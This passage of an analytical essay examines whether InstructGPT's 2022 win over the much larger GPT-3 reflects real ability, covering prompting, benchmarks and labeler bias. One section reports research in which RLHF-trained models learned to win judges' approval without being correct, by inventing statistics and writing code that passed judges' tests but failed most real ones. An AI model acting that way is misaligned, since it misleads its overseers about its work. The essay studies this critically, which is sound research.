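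"Not significantly" could also describe a real change. Suppose OpenAI had made 500 independent comparisons for a model on each kind of prompt, roughly the number its head-to-head results imply. If the win rates were near 50%, each would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, and the difference between them would have a margin of about 6.2. The test can rule out a collapse in InstructGPT's lead, but it could easily have missed a real drop of 5 points.

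OpenAI's post could also suggest more than the researchers tested. It says that labelers preferred InstructGPT on both kinds of prompt, and that this held when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix. But the researchers tried the prefix only on InstructGPT prompts. They left it out for the GPT-3 prompts because customers had already designed those to work well with GPT-3.

The March 2022 version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is the better one for checking this result, because the section that describes the evaluation in the later NeurIPS version doesn't mention the GPT-3 prompts.

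### How different the two kinds of prompt were

InstructGPT's training data included a fair number of prompts like Casey's story, which makes the test less convincing. Labelers marked 15.5% of the prompts in the ranking data and 17.9% of those in the demonstrations as "continuation style", meaning that the user supplied text for the model to continue. Labelers also wrote training prompts with several worked examples, a format that GPT-3's users relied on heavily.

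The evaluation rules also covered these formats, explaining that a user might specify a task by giving examples or by writing the start of the output. If the prompt was "There once was a wise frog named Julius", for example, labelers should assume that the user wanted the rest of the story. InstructGPT had therefore learned from people who rewarded good continuations, and was judged by people with the same idea of what a good continuation was.

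The illustrative prompts for GPT-3 and InstructGPT overlap in kind. Some GPT-3 prompts are plain instructions, such as a request to name some rare gems, and some InstructGPT prompts are text to continue, such as a news article followed by "Tl;dr:", internet shorthand for a summary. The opening of one chat prompt, which describes a helpful, creative, clever and very friendly AI assistant, appears in both lists. Because the researchers wrote these examples to resemble real prompts, the examples can't show how large the overlap was, but they suggest that customers didn't divide neatly into two groups.

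The GPT-3 prompts may not have been the best its users could write, either, because the researchers left out prompts from finished products. A company that had spent weeks perfecting a prompt for GPT-3 would probably have been using it in a product by then. One of the illustrative GPT-3 prompts is just the sentence "I like to play Call of Duty" written four times. It is hard to say what a good answer would be, so labelers can learn little about either model from prompts like this.

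More importantly, both sets of prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the group was biased towards those employees' networks. People with early access to the same product probably wanted similar things from it, whichever model they chose. Switching from InstructGPT prompts to GPT-3 prompts changes how requests are worded more than it changes who is asking or what they want.

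### Prompts from outside OpenAI's customer base

Ouyang and colleagues report one human evaluation that used prompts from a different source, but they designed it to measure toxicity. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model will continue them offensively. One describes a team's one-year suspension for hazing and stops at the word "so". Three 175B models continued 1,729 of these openings, with and without an instruction to be respectful. Labelers rated how toxic and how plausible each continuation was, then ranked the outputs.

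The SFT model ranked last, behind even GPT-3, although labelers had preferred it to GPT-3 by a wide margin on customers' prompts. Of the three models, it wrote the least toxic continuations but also the least plausible, and the researchers suspect that they were very short or broken. This may be because most of the demonstrations it learned from were short.

So the order of two models can reverse when the task changes from answering requests to finishing sentences. The experiment doesn't show that the small InstructGPT would lose to GPT-3 on such prompts, because it used only 175B models, included an unusually large share of toxic openings, and had labelers value respectful and plausible text over usefulness. But the SFT model had learned to follow instructions from the same demonstrations as InstructGPT, and it lost its lead over GPT-3 when the task changed.

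The evidence from programming questions is more favorable to InstructGPT but thinner. Code made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data. One sample asks about the purpose of a list in a short program that calculates binomial coefficients. GPT-3 turned the question into a multiple-choice quiz, while InstructGPT explained what the list was for, though not quite correctly. The researchers say GPT-3 answers this question about half the time, so the sample understates its ability. They chose the prompt as an illustration and didn't measure performance on code more systematically.

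InstructGPT did worse with prompts that contained false premises, which were also rare in its training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the 175B version offered several theories, including that chewing a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that the model accepts false premises because it saw so few of them in training. If they are right, its training in following instructions carried over to code but did not teach it to question a prompt's premise, and InstructGPT would have less of an advantage on a test with many trick questions.

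### Whether anyone can repeat the comparison

Outside researchers can no longer run the original GPT-3 through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for all four GPT-3 base models on the API (ada, babbage, curie and davinci). OpenAI shut down the InstructGPT models available to customers, such as text-davinci-001, on the same day. Its announcement also covers two earlier models with "instruct-beta" in their names.

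OpenAI replaced the base models with babbage-002 and davinci-002, and the InstructGPT models with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It then scheduled all three replacements to close on 28 September 2026. None of them is on OpenAI's later list of upcoming shutdowns, as expected if they closed on time. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange continued access to a model after its shutdown date, but it doesn't promise this for any particular model.

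Outsiders could never repeat the comparison exactly, because the InstructGPT models on the API differed slightly from those in the paper. Outsiders also lack the prompts, since the paper prints invented examples in place of what customers wrote. However, OpenAI's online repository for the paper includes the labeling instructions and samples of both models' outputs on public benchmarks. A researcher could ask new people to judge those outputs, with or without the instructions, to test how the instructions affect their judgments, but on academic tasks rather than customers' requests.

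A full test would have to use newer models in place of GPT-3, and it would measure how much of a small model's lead comes from evaluating it with prompts and labelers similar to those used in its training. A developer could collect prompts and rankings from two unrelated populations, such as office workers in one country and students in another, and train a small model on each population's data. Both small models would then be compared with the same large base model on both populations' prompts. People would judge the answers to prompts they had written themselves, without instructions from the developer.

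Each small model would have one test at home, with the population it learned from, and one away. Averaging over the two models gives:

$$\text{effect of the match} = \text{home win rate} - \text{away win rate}$$

$$\text{general improvement} = \text{away win rate} - 50\%$$

Suppose the small models beat the large one in 67% of comparisons when the prompts and labelers came from the same sources as in training, and in 61% when both came from elsewhere. The match with training would then account for 6 points of the 17-point lead over an even split, and 11 points would remain. If the second win rate were below 50%, the small models would have won the first comparison because of the match. OpenAI's experiment with five groups of labelers followed a similar logic, but it tested reward models rather than finished ones and kept the same source of prompts throughout.

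Such a test would need only about 500 independent comparisons for each of the four pairings of model and population, or about 2,000 in all, to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. Recruiting people who have real requests of their own would be harder than collecting the judgments.

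## Whether better prompting closes the gap

The customers who wrote prompts for GPT-3 may not have been especially good at it. A stronger test of the elicitation view is to give GPT-3 an expert-written prompt and see whether labelers still prefer InstructGPT. OpenAI ran a small version of this test in 2022, and other researchers have since explored how much prompting can improve newer base models.

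### The prefix competition

OpenAI chose its few-shot prefix through a contest between two of the InstructGPT researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, according to a footnote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Each spent an hour interacting with GPT-3 and came up with two prefixes. The reward model then scored the answers GPT-3 gave to a set of validation prompts with each prefix. One of Almeida's scored highest, and OpenAI placed it before the user's prompt whenever it tested "prompted" GPT-3.

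Two hours of work is very little compared with the roughly 20,000 hours of human feedback that went into InstructGPT. OpenAI tried five learning rates for the 175B SFT model but only four prefixes for GPT-3. A longer search would probably have found a better prefix, since nothing suggests that the best of the four was close to the best possible.

The selection rule helped GPT-3 because it used the reward model to pick the prefix whose answers labelers would probably like best. The model often mispredicts individual choices, but its average score over many prompts should be a decent guide to which of the four prefixes is best. InstructGPT benefited far more from the same reward model, which scored its responses throughout reinforcement learning.

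OpenAI also used one prefix for every kind of request. Someone who wanted product descriptions from GPT-3 would normally show it other product descriptions, but this prefix had to work for stories, summaries and trivia questions. The prefix also had to fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window along with the user's prompt and the answer. Most test prompts were short enough to leave room for some brief examples, but not for a long set of sample conversations.

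OpenAI left the prefix out of the test on GPT-3 prompts. That makes sense for a prompt that contains its own examples, since a second set might confuse the model, but less sense for a bare request such as "Name some rare gems", where the prefix might well have helped.

### The fall from 85% to 71%

The prefix cut the 175B InstructGPT's head-to-head win rate against the 175B GPT-3 from 85% to 71%. An even match would be 50%, so InstructGPT's lead fell from 35 points to 21. If w₀ is InstructGPT's win rate against plain GPT-3 and w₁ its win rate against prompted GPT-3, then:

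$$\text{share of the lead closed} = \frac{w_0 - w_1}{w_0 - 50} = \frac{85 - 71}{85 - 50} = 40\%$$

Both win rates have margins of error, so the share of the gap that the prefix closed could be anywhere from about 27% to 53% if the two comparisons are independent. The prefix looks slightly more effective when measured in odds. InstructGPT's odds of winning fell from 5.7:1 to about 2.4:1, which is nearly halfway to even odds on a logarithmic scale.

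A prefix that took an hour to write therefore closed about two fifths of the gap between a base model and the same model after all of OpenAI's fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of OpenAI's remark that GPT-3's abilities were "difficult to elicit through prompt engineering alone", because some of them were easy to elicit. The contest was too short to show that the rest were difficult.

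The calculation assumes that the prefix would have had no effect on InstructGPT. On customers' prompts, Ouyang and colleagues describe adding it only to GPT-3. The prefix would presumably have helped InstructGPT less, since that model had already learned to follow instructions, but a well-chosen example can also guide the tone or length of a model's response.

### Prompted GPT-3 against the small InstructGPT

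Labelers still preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given the prefix. According to the main chart's caption, the InstructGPT models were significantly better than GPT-3 with or without the prefix, but the caption doesn't specifically compare the 1.3B model with prefixed GPT-3.

Other figures allow a rough estimate of the gap between prompted GPT-3 and the small InstructGPT. In labelers' quality ratings, prompted GPT-3 was about level with the FLAN and T0 models, which won fewer than 30% of their comparisons with the 175B SFT model. The small InstructGPT won more than 50% of its comparisons with SFT, if Davidson and colleagues read the chart correctly. That would leave a gap of 20 points or more. The published margins of error for similar win rates are about 2 points either way, so the chart's error bars for these two models very likely don't overlap.

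The estimate is unreliable because models with similar ratings can have different win rates, and the 71% result suggests a much higher win rate for prompted GPT-3. The ranking of the models is more certain than the size of the gaps between them.

How much of the small model's lead the prefix closed is also uncertain, but it has limits. The prefix cut the large InstructGPT's odds of winning by a factor of about 2.3, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same effect against the small InstructGPT. If that holds, the small model's odds against plain GPT-3 must have been better than 2.3 to 1, a win rate above about 70%, because it still beat GPT-3 with the prefix. If the small model was no better than the large InstructGPT, its win rate against plain GPT-3 was at most 85%.

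| Small InstructGPT's assumed win rate against plain GPT-3 | Implied win rate against prompted GPT-3 | Share of the lead closed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 71% | 40% |
| 78% | 61% | About 60% |
| 70% | 50% | All of it |

On these assumptions, the prefix cut the small model's lead by at least as large a share as it cut the large model's. The last row is unlikely, given the gap on the chart. A value between 40% and 60% fits the published figures best, but this is only a rough guide because the Bradley-Terry model had already overestimated InstructGPT's lead over FLAN and T0.

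### A task on which examples did close the gap

On some tasks, a few examples were enough to eliminate InstructGPT's advantage over a GPT-3 of the same size. OpenAI tested its models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which a model labels short texts, such as a line from a film review, as positive or negative. It ran the test once with only an instruction and once with an instruction and 15 labeled examples.

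| Model | Accuracy with instruction only | Accuracy with 15 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B GPT-3 | 59.2% | 84.2% |
| 1.3B InstructGPT | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| 6B GPT-3 | 61.6% | 93.0% |
| 6B InstructGPT | 90.1% | 92.3% |

With only the instruction, the 1.3B InstructGPT led GPT-3 by 22 points, but the two were level once both had examples. At 6B, a lead of more than 28 points also disappeared with examples. OpenAI counted the label to which the model gave the higher probability of the two, so GPT-3 couldn't lose points by rambling or writing another review. The examples seem to have clarified what the labels meant and how to use them.

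This is close to an ideal case for prompting, because sorting text into two categories is easy to demonstrate and 15 examples cover most of what a model needs to know about the task. But customers seldom asked for classification. The labelers' preferences depended mostly on requests for things like an advertisement or a story about a bear, and what makes those good is much harder to show in a few examples.

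### A longer prompt at Anthropic

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, was testing a more ambitious prompt at about the same time. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues gave base models 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt was 4,600 words long, more than twice what GPT-3's context window could hold, but Anthropic's models could take in 8,192 tokens. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without tuning it for any test.

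In the human evaluation, contractors from Amazon's Mechanical Turk asked for help with any text-based task they liked and picked the better of two models' replies, making about 6,000 comparisons. Every model had some kind of prompt or had been trained to imitate one, because a base model without one was very unlikely to keep to the format of a conversation. Askell and colleagues write in their summary that people significantly preferred prompted models, but the human evaluation compared the full prompt only with weaker versions of it. It also included no model trained on human feedback, so it can't show how much a prompt like this would have narrowed InstructGPT's lead.

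In Askell and colleagues' study, where every model attempted the task, contractors' preference for larger models rose steadily from about 200 million parameters to 13 billion, then barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the judging, since the contractors had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. If judges can't see the difference between a 13B model and a 52B one, the larger model's size will barely improve its ratings, however well someone prompts it. OpenAI's labelers had more training and could ask the researchers questions, so they may have noticed more.

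The prompt also helped large models more than small ones. On programming tests, it made the smaller models worse and the 13B and 52B models better. On about 200 questions that the researchers wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the prompt made accuracy rise faster with model size. A comparison without good prompts may therefore understate the abilities of large base models more than those of small ones.

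Askell and colleagues also tried to build the prompt into the model, which they call context distillation. They trained a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original made with it. If C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy, training minimizes:

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

The right-hand side measures how far the copy's predictions are from the original's. This differs from training on the prompt's text. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list will learn to predict lists of numbers without predicting 64 at the start of its next output.

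Contractors preferred the prompted model to its distilled copy about 53% of the time. Distillation had therefore moved most of the prompt's effect into the model's parameters without any human rankings, which suggests that fine-tuning makes some of the same kinds of changes as a prompt.

### Three examples and a system prompt

By 2023, researchers were claiming that prompting could close the gap completely. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a method that places a general instruction and three fixed examples before each request. The researchers tested it on 1,000 instructions from nine existing datasets, scoring answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the versions their developers had fine-tuned, in Llama's case with human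 feedback as well as demonstrations.

The style of the three examples mattered. Lin and colleagues observed that when a base model was prompted with ordinary examples, people often disliked its answers even if they had no factual errors. An ordinary example might answer a question about renewable energy with just a list of energy sources. Lin and colleagues rewrote their examples to acknowledge the question, give some background, list the points in detail and finish with a friendly summary. They took the idea from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose answers people found more appealing.

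So the URIAL prompt contains some of what other models had already learned from human feedback. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) describes a method that borrows even more directly. For each request, it finds similar questions among 9,716 prompts and shows the Llama 2 base model how GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI had fine-tuned, answered them. Lowe and Almeida knew what OpenAI's labelers liked, but they had no polished chatbot whose answers they could copy.

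URIAL's scores also can't be converted into a win rate like OpenAI's. URIAL's answers were rated on six separate qualities, whereas OpenAI's labelers chose between two answers. A warm, well-organized answer may score higher on clarity and engagement without being more useful. URIAL's test instructions also came from public datasets rather than from customers' own tasks.

For a second kind of evidence, Lin and colleagues had the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B write answers, then checked which token the base model would have put next at each point, given the answer so far. The fine-tuned model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", while facts such as the name and weight of a dog breed mostly stayed the same. The differences were largest near the start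 of the answer.

These percentages overstate how similar the two models would be in use. The base model was continuing an answer that the fine-tuned model had already begun, so its own earlier choices could not lead it off topic. In a 200-token answer, its first choice would differ at about 45 points, and one early difference can decide whether the model answers the question or writes another question. GPT-3 failed the serendipity prompt from its first few words. Much English text is also easy to predict, so two competent models should agree on many tokens however they were trained.

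But the result helps explain why short prompts can work well. If most of the difference lies in how an answer begins and is organized, a few examples can supply it. Lin and colleagues report that the base model could answer fluently when they gave it only the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

### How base models have changed since GPT-3

The base models in the later tests were trained on more text than GPT-3, and on different text. *In-Context Alignment* reports that Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times GPT-3's 300 billion. GPT-3 appeared more than two years before ChatGPT, so its training text can't have included conversations with ChatGPT. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule out that newer models were trained on other models' outputs. It describes the text of davinci-002, one of OpenAI's later replacements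 for GPT-3, as relatively free of this influence.

A base model trained on thousands of chatbot answers needs less help to produce one. URIAL's results may therefore reflect the chatbot text on the internet in 2023 more than what GPT-3 could have done in 2022. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because developers seldom disclose how much of their training text looks like a conversation with an assistant.

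Not all newer base models behave like assistants. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) includes an example in which the base version of Ministral 3, a small model from late 2025, continues the text of an instruction instead of following it, much as GPT-3 did. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares sample answers from two families of base models. The Qwen3 models broke tasks into numbered steps, while the Llama 3 models often repeated definitions or echoed the prompt. How much of the gap prompting can close probably varies a good deal between these families.

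Recent comparisons also conflict on which kind of model does better. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) gave base and fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen 32 examples each, chosen for similarity to the case at hand, and asked them to detect illicit advertising. The fine-tuned versions did better in all three families, which the researchers attribute to closer attention to the task's requirements. Examples had removed InstructGPT's lead on sentiment labeling, a simpler classification task, so prompting won't necessarily close the gap on every classification task.

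Labelers preferred the fine-tuned model, but *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted people's behavior better than their fine-tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. Changing the prompt format made little difference. Training on labelers' preferences makes a model respond like a helpful assistant, which is not how most people behave.

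### How much prompting explains, and how to find out

Better prompting could plausibly have closed about half of InstructGPT's lead in 2022. The prefix added to GPT-3's prompts, found in only two hours of searching, closed roughly 40% of the 175B InstructGPT's lead and perhaps 40–60% of the 1.3B model's. More time, and a separate prompt for each kind of task, would probably have raised those figures. URIAL suggests they could go much higher, but it used better base models, and its prompt writers could copy ChatGPT. No published test shows a prompt that would have made labelers prefer the 175B GPT-3 to the 1.3B InstructGPT.

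An experiment could measure how much of the gap better prompting closes by varying the time spent writing prompts. Researchers would take a large base model trained on text from before ChatGPT and a small model of the same family fine-tuned on human feedback. Several people would write prompts for the base model with time limits of 1, 10 and 100 hours, and could use a different prompt for each type of task. One group of labelers would choose the best prompts, and another would compare the two models on new requests.

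The researchers could then plot the share of the lead that prompting closed against the hours spent on it. If the share levelled off at 60%, the remaining 40% would be a fair estimate of what fine-tuning added that prompting could not. If it kept climbing and passed 100%, the small model would have won only because too little work had gone into prompting GPT-3. The researchers should also give the small model a prompt of its own, in case it improves too. Detecting a 5-point drop in the small model's win rate from one budget of hours to the next would take around 1,500 independent comparisons at each budget.

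Getting the right base model is harder. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-3 from its API, and the base versions of its later models aren't generally available. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) relied on an OpenAI program for outside researchers to get access to the base version of GPT-4.

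## Whether labelers' preference tracks correctness and ability

A better prompt might have made labelers like GPT-3's answers more. But people can like a wrong answer, and they can prefer a model that would do worse at harder work. The 2022 result therefore doesn't show that the small InstructGPT was the more capable model. On tests with right and wrong answers, it did worse than the 175B GPT-3 almost everywhere.

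### How the small InstructGPT scored on public tests

OpenAI ran its models on public language tests that a computer can grade, and an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists the scores. In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of a scene and picks the most sensible of four endings. In DROP, it answers questions about a passage that require some counting or comparing, such as which age group in a city had the second most people. In SQuADv2, it answers questions from a background paragraph and has to notice when the answer isn't there. The fourth test is translation from French to English.

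| Test | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, no examples (% correct) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| DROP, with examples (F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| SQuADv2, with examples (F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| French to English, with examples (BLEU) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

The 175B GPT-3 also beat the small InstructGPT on four other tests, which cover sentiment, pronouns, logical inference and questions in a conversation. It was ahead on all eight tests, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Some of the leads were narrow. Without examples, GPT-3 got 77 of 104 pronoun questions right, and the small InstructGPT got 72. The appendix has two rows for summarization, but they are identical, which looks like a copying error.

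OpenAI's training barely changed the small model's scores in the table. On HellaSwag it added 0.3 points, while going from 1.3B to 175B parameters added 23. On the other three tests, the small InstructGPT scored below the GPT-3 of its own size. The training did help on some tests when the model was given only an instruction, as with labeling sentiment. But although labelers preferred the small trained model to a GPT-3 over a hundred times its size, the extra size raised scores on most of these tests far more than the training did.

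Some of the scores depend on style as well as ability. DROP and SQuADv2 use F1, which compares the words in a model's answer with those in a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. The reference answer to the question about age groups is "25 to 44". A model that replied "The second-largest age group was 25 to 44" would be right but would score only about 55 out of 100, so a model that had learned to answer in full sentences could lose points. On HellaSwag, the model writes nothing. OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to the four endings, so answering in full sentences can't explain the 23-point gap.

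The scoring also hid GPT-3's worst fault, its tendency to answer a question and then make up more questions. OpenAI cut off every written answer at the first line break, so the extra text didn't lower GPT-3's score. Labelers would have preferred the other model's answer because of it. The tests therefore come closer to measuring how well a model can do a task once someone has got it to try, and GPT-3 did better by that measure.

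TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, is an exception. OpenAI used specially trained models to grade the answers. When the prompt included an instruction to be careful, these models graded 33.9% of the small InstructGPT's answers as both true and informative, compared with 22.6% for the 175B GPT-3. Size hardly helped GPT-3 on this test, since its 1.3B version scored 21.2% with the same instruction. The exception is shaky, though, because human raters scored the small InstructGPT slightly below a GPT-3 of its own size, while the automatic grades put it above.

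A larger comparison by outside researchers suggests that a model can learn to follow instructions without losing accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as question answering and summarization, using the same few-shot prompts for every model. The most accurate was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The other two in the top three were a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model with similar training and a 530-billion-parameter base model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

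Liang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's much smaller instruction-trained models, and none of them made the top three. Size still seems to have mattered among models that could follow instructions. But these were the models OpenAI sold through its API, not the ones in its paper, and Liang and colleagues note that very little is known about how OpenAI built text-davinci-002. Test scores are not a pure measure of ability either, since Liang and colleagues found that the wording and format of a prompt could move the same model's accuracy on the same task from 30% to 80%.

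### A loss of ability that labelers hardly noticed

Comparing OpenAI's own models tests more directly whether labelers notice a change in ability. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers liked the PPO and PPO-ptx models about equally, although only PPO-ptx's training mixed in GPT-3's original training text.

The two 175B versions had very different test scores. With worked examples, the PPO model scored 52.0 on SQuADv2 and the PPO-ptx model scored 69.9. On translation they scored 26.6 and 36.8. Longer answers might explain part of the gap, but the PPO model was also 6 points behind on HellaSwag, where style doesn't affect the score.

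Labelers were nearly indifferent between two models whose scores on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, differed by 18 points. That gap is larger than the 11 points between the 1.3B GPT-3 and the 175B GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large.

There are two possible reasons. Customers may seldom have asked for anything that exposed the loss, or labelers may have missed errors in the answers. The mix of customers' prompts makes the first quite likely. Only 2.6% of the prompts were questions about a supplied text, and almost all were in English, so a labeler could judge hundreds of outputs without seeing a task like SQuADv2 or French translation. The first reason would mean the labelers were good judges of a narrow set of requests. The second would cast more doubt on their judgment, and researchers have since looked for missed errors in other models' answers.

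### Models that sounded like ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitations. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which people had posted online.

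They then showed 71 Mechanical Turk crowdworkers pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, without revealing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Across 255 prompts, the crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. Natural Questions asks for short facts, such as when a film came out.

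| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| 13B base model | 20 |
| 13B model trained on ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| 13B model trained on questions and answers like those in the test | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

The broad imitation training made the 13B model less accurate than its base model, even though crowdworkers rated it close to ChatGPT. It had learned the style of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as classified by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%.

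Gudibande and colleagues compared ChatGPT's and the imitation model's answers to a question about how actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, improves on an older one called REINFORCE. Both answers opened with a short overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary, but the researchers judged ChatGPT's mostly correct and the imitation model's completely inaccurate. A crowdworker who hadn't studied the subject would have had trouble telling them apart.

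The crowdworkers gave higher ratings to imitation models built on larger base models, while extra imitation data soon stopped affecting the ratings. This suggests that preference can reflect some of the ability that size adds, at least when every model attempts the task.

That condition also limits what the study implies about InstructGPT. Style can decide which of two on-topic answers a labeler prefers when they are close in quality, but GPT-3 often lost to InstructGPT because it didn't answer at all. Gudibande and colleagues similarly found that their base models often failed to follow instructions, while the imitation models stayed on task. Their results support the idea that a small model can become much more useful without knowing more, and also show how easily judges can mistake greater usefulness for greater knowledge.

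Gudibande and colleagues also suggest that training a model on answers containing facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess. OpenAI trained all three sizes of InstructGPT on demonstrations written by people, who could look things up. A 1.3B model can store far fewer facts than a 175B one, so more of those demonstrations would have contained facts it hadn't learned. If the suggestion is right, this training would have encouraged guessing most in the 1.3B model, but OpenAI's tests don't show whether this happened.

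### Learning to convince the judges

Imitation models weren't optimized for human preferences, so they can't show what happens when a model is rewarded for winning approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that case by training 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after this training.

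In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers and had three minutes for each question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

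Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and the task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

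| Task and reward | Rise in judges' approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness hardly changed. In one answer, the trained model made up economic statistics that led a judge to agree with it. Its programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-PPO version passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the judge's first test.

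Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the question-answering experiment and report a serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer gave the model enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was correct.

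Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that could read the whole story, and a prompt that had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments, so they haven't shown that judges would have become better at spotting wrong answers. But the finding that PPO raised approval without raising correctness no longer holds for the one setup they fixed.

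A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many developers shorten long inputs to save computing power, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates human judges who have no time to read it. Both points are fair about some training in practice, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to give the model the text it needed.

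The programming result is more reliable. The training program also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and related limits explained most of the effect. The result's main weakness is that the model was trained on two easy tests rather than on people's preferences, although the judges' verdicts correlated with those tests nearly as well as with one another.

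For InstructGPT, the flaw in the experiment on questions may be more instructive than the original finding. If a model lacks the information to answer a question, and the reward model used to train it can't check the answer, it can learn little except how to sound right. The 1.3B InstructGPT may have been in a similar position whenever a customer asked about a fact it hadn't stored, since its 6B reward model couldn't look the fact up either. About 12% of customers' prompts were questions with no source text, so this could have affected a noticeable minority of answers. It wouldn't have affected requests such as a story about a frog, which have no correct answer.

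### Length and confidence

Judges may also reward features that have little to do with knowledge or usefulness, such as length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied how length relates to reward in RLHF. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, it found that a model gave longer but lower-quality answers after being trained with a reward model that had learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

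OpenAI had already seen length influence labelers' preferences in its work on summaries, where it explained about a third of the advantage of models trained on human feedback. Length may have mattered less for InstructGPT, because OpenAI told labelers to mark down long and rambling answers. GPT-3 also tended to keep going after it should have stopped, so a labeler who simply favored longer outputs might often have chosen it. Length is therefore a more plausible explanation for differences between the fine-tuned models than for the small InstructGPT's win over GPT-3.

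Confidence is another such feature. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment with outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also affected which errors they noticed. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that RLHF may make a model more assertive, but it studied annotation more than training.

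A bias towards assertive answers does not easily explain the 2022 comparison, because InstructGPT tended to hedge too much. On the question about the cannonball and the pumpkin, GPT-3 gave the more confident answer, so the bias would have helped GPT-3 there. The finding that preferences underweight factual errors is more relevant, since it could lead labelers to favor a fluent small model despite its mistakes, whatever its tone.

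These studies used other models, other judges and mostly harder questions, and none of them rechecked the outputs that OpenAI's labelers judged. They give good reason to doubt that a preference for the small InstructGPT meant its facts were right, but they don't show how many of its wins depended on an error that a labeler missed.

### Why the preference could be right anyway

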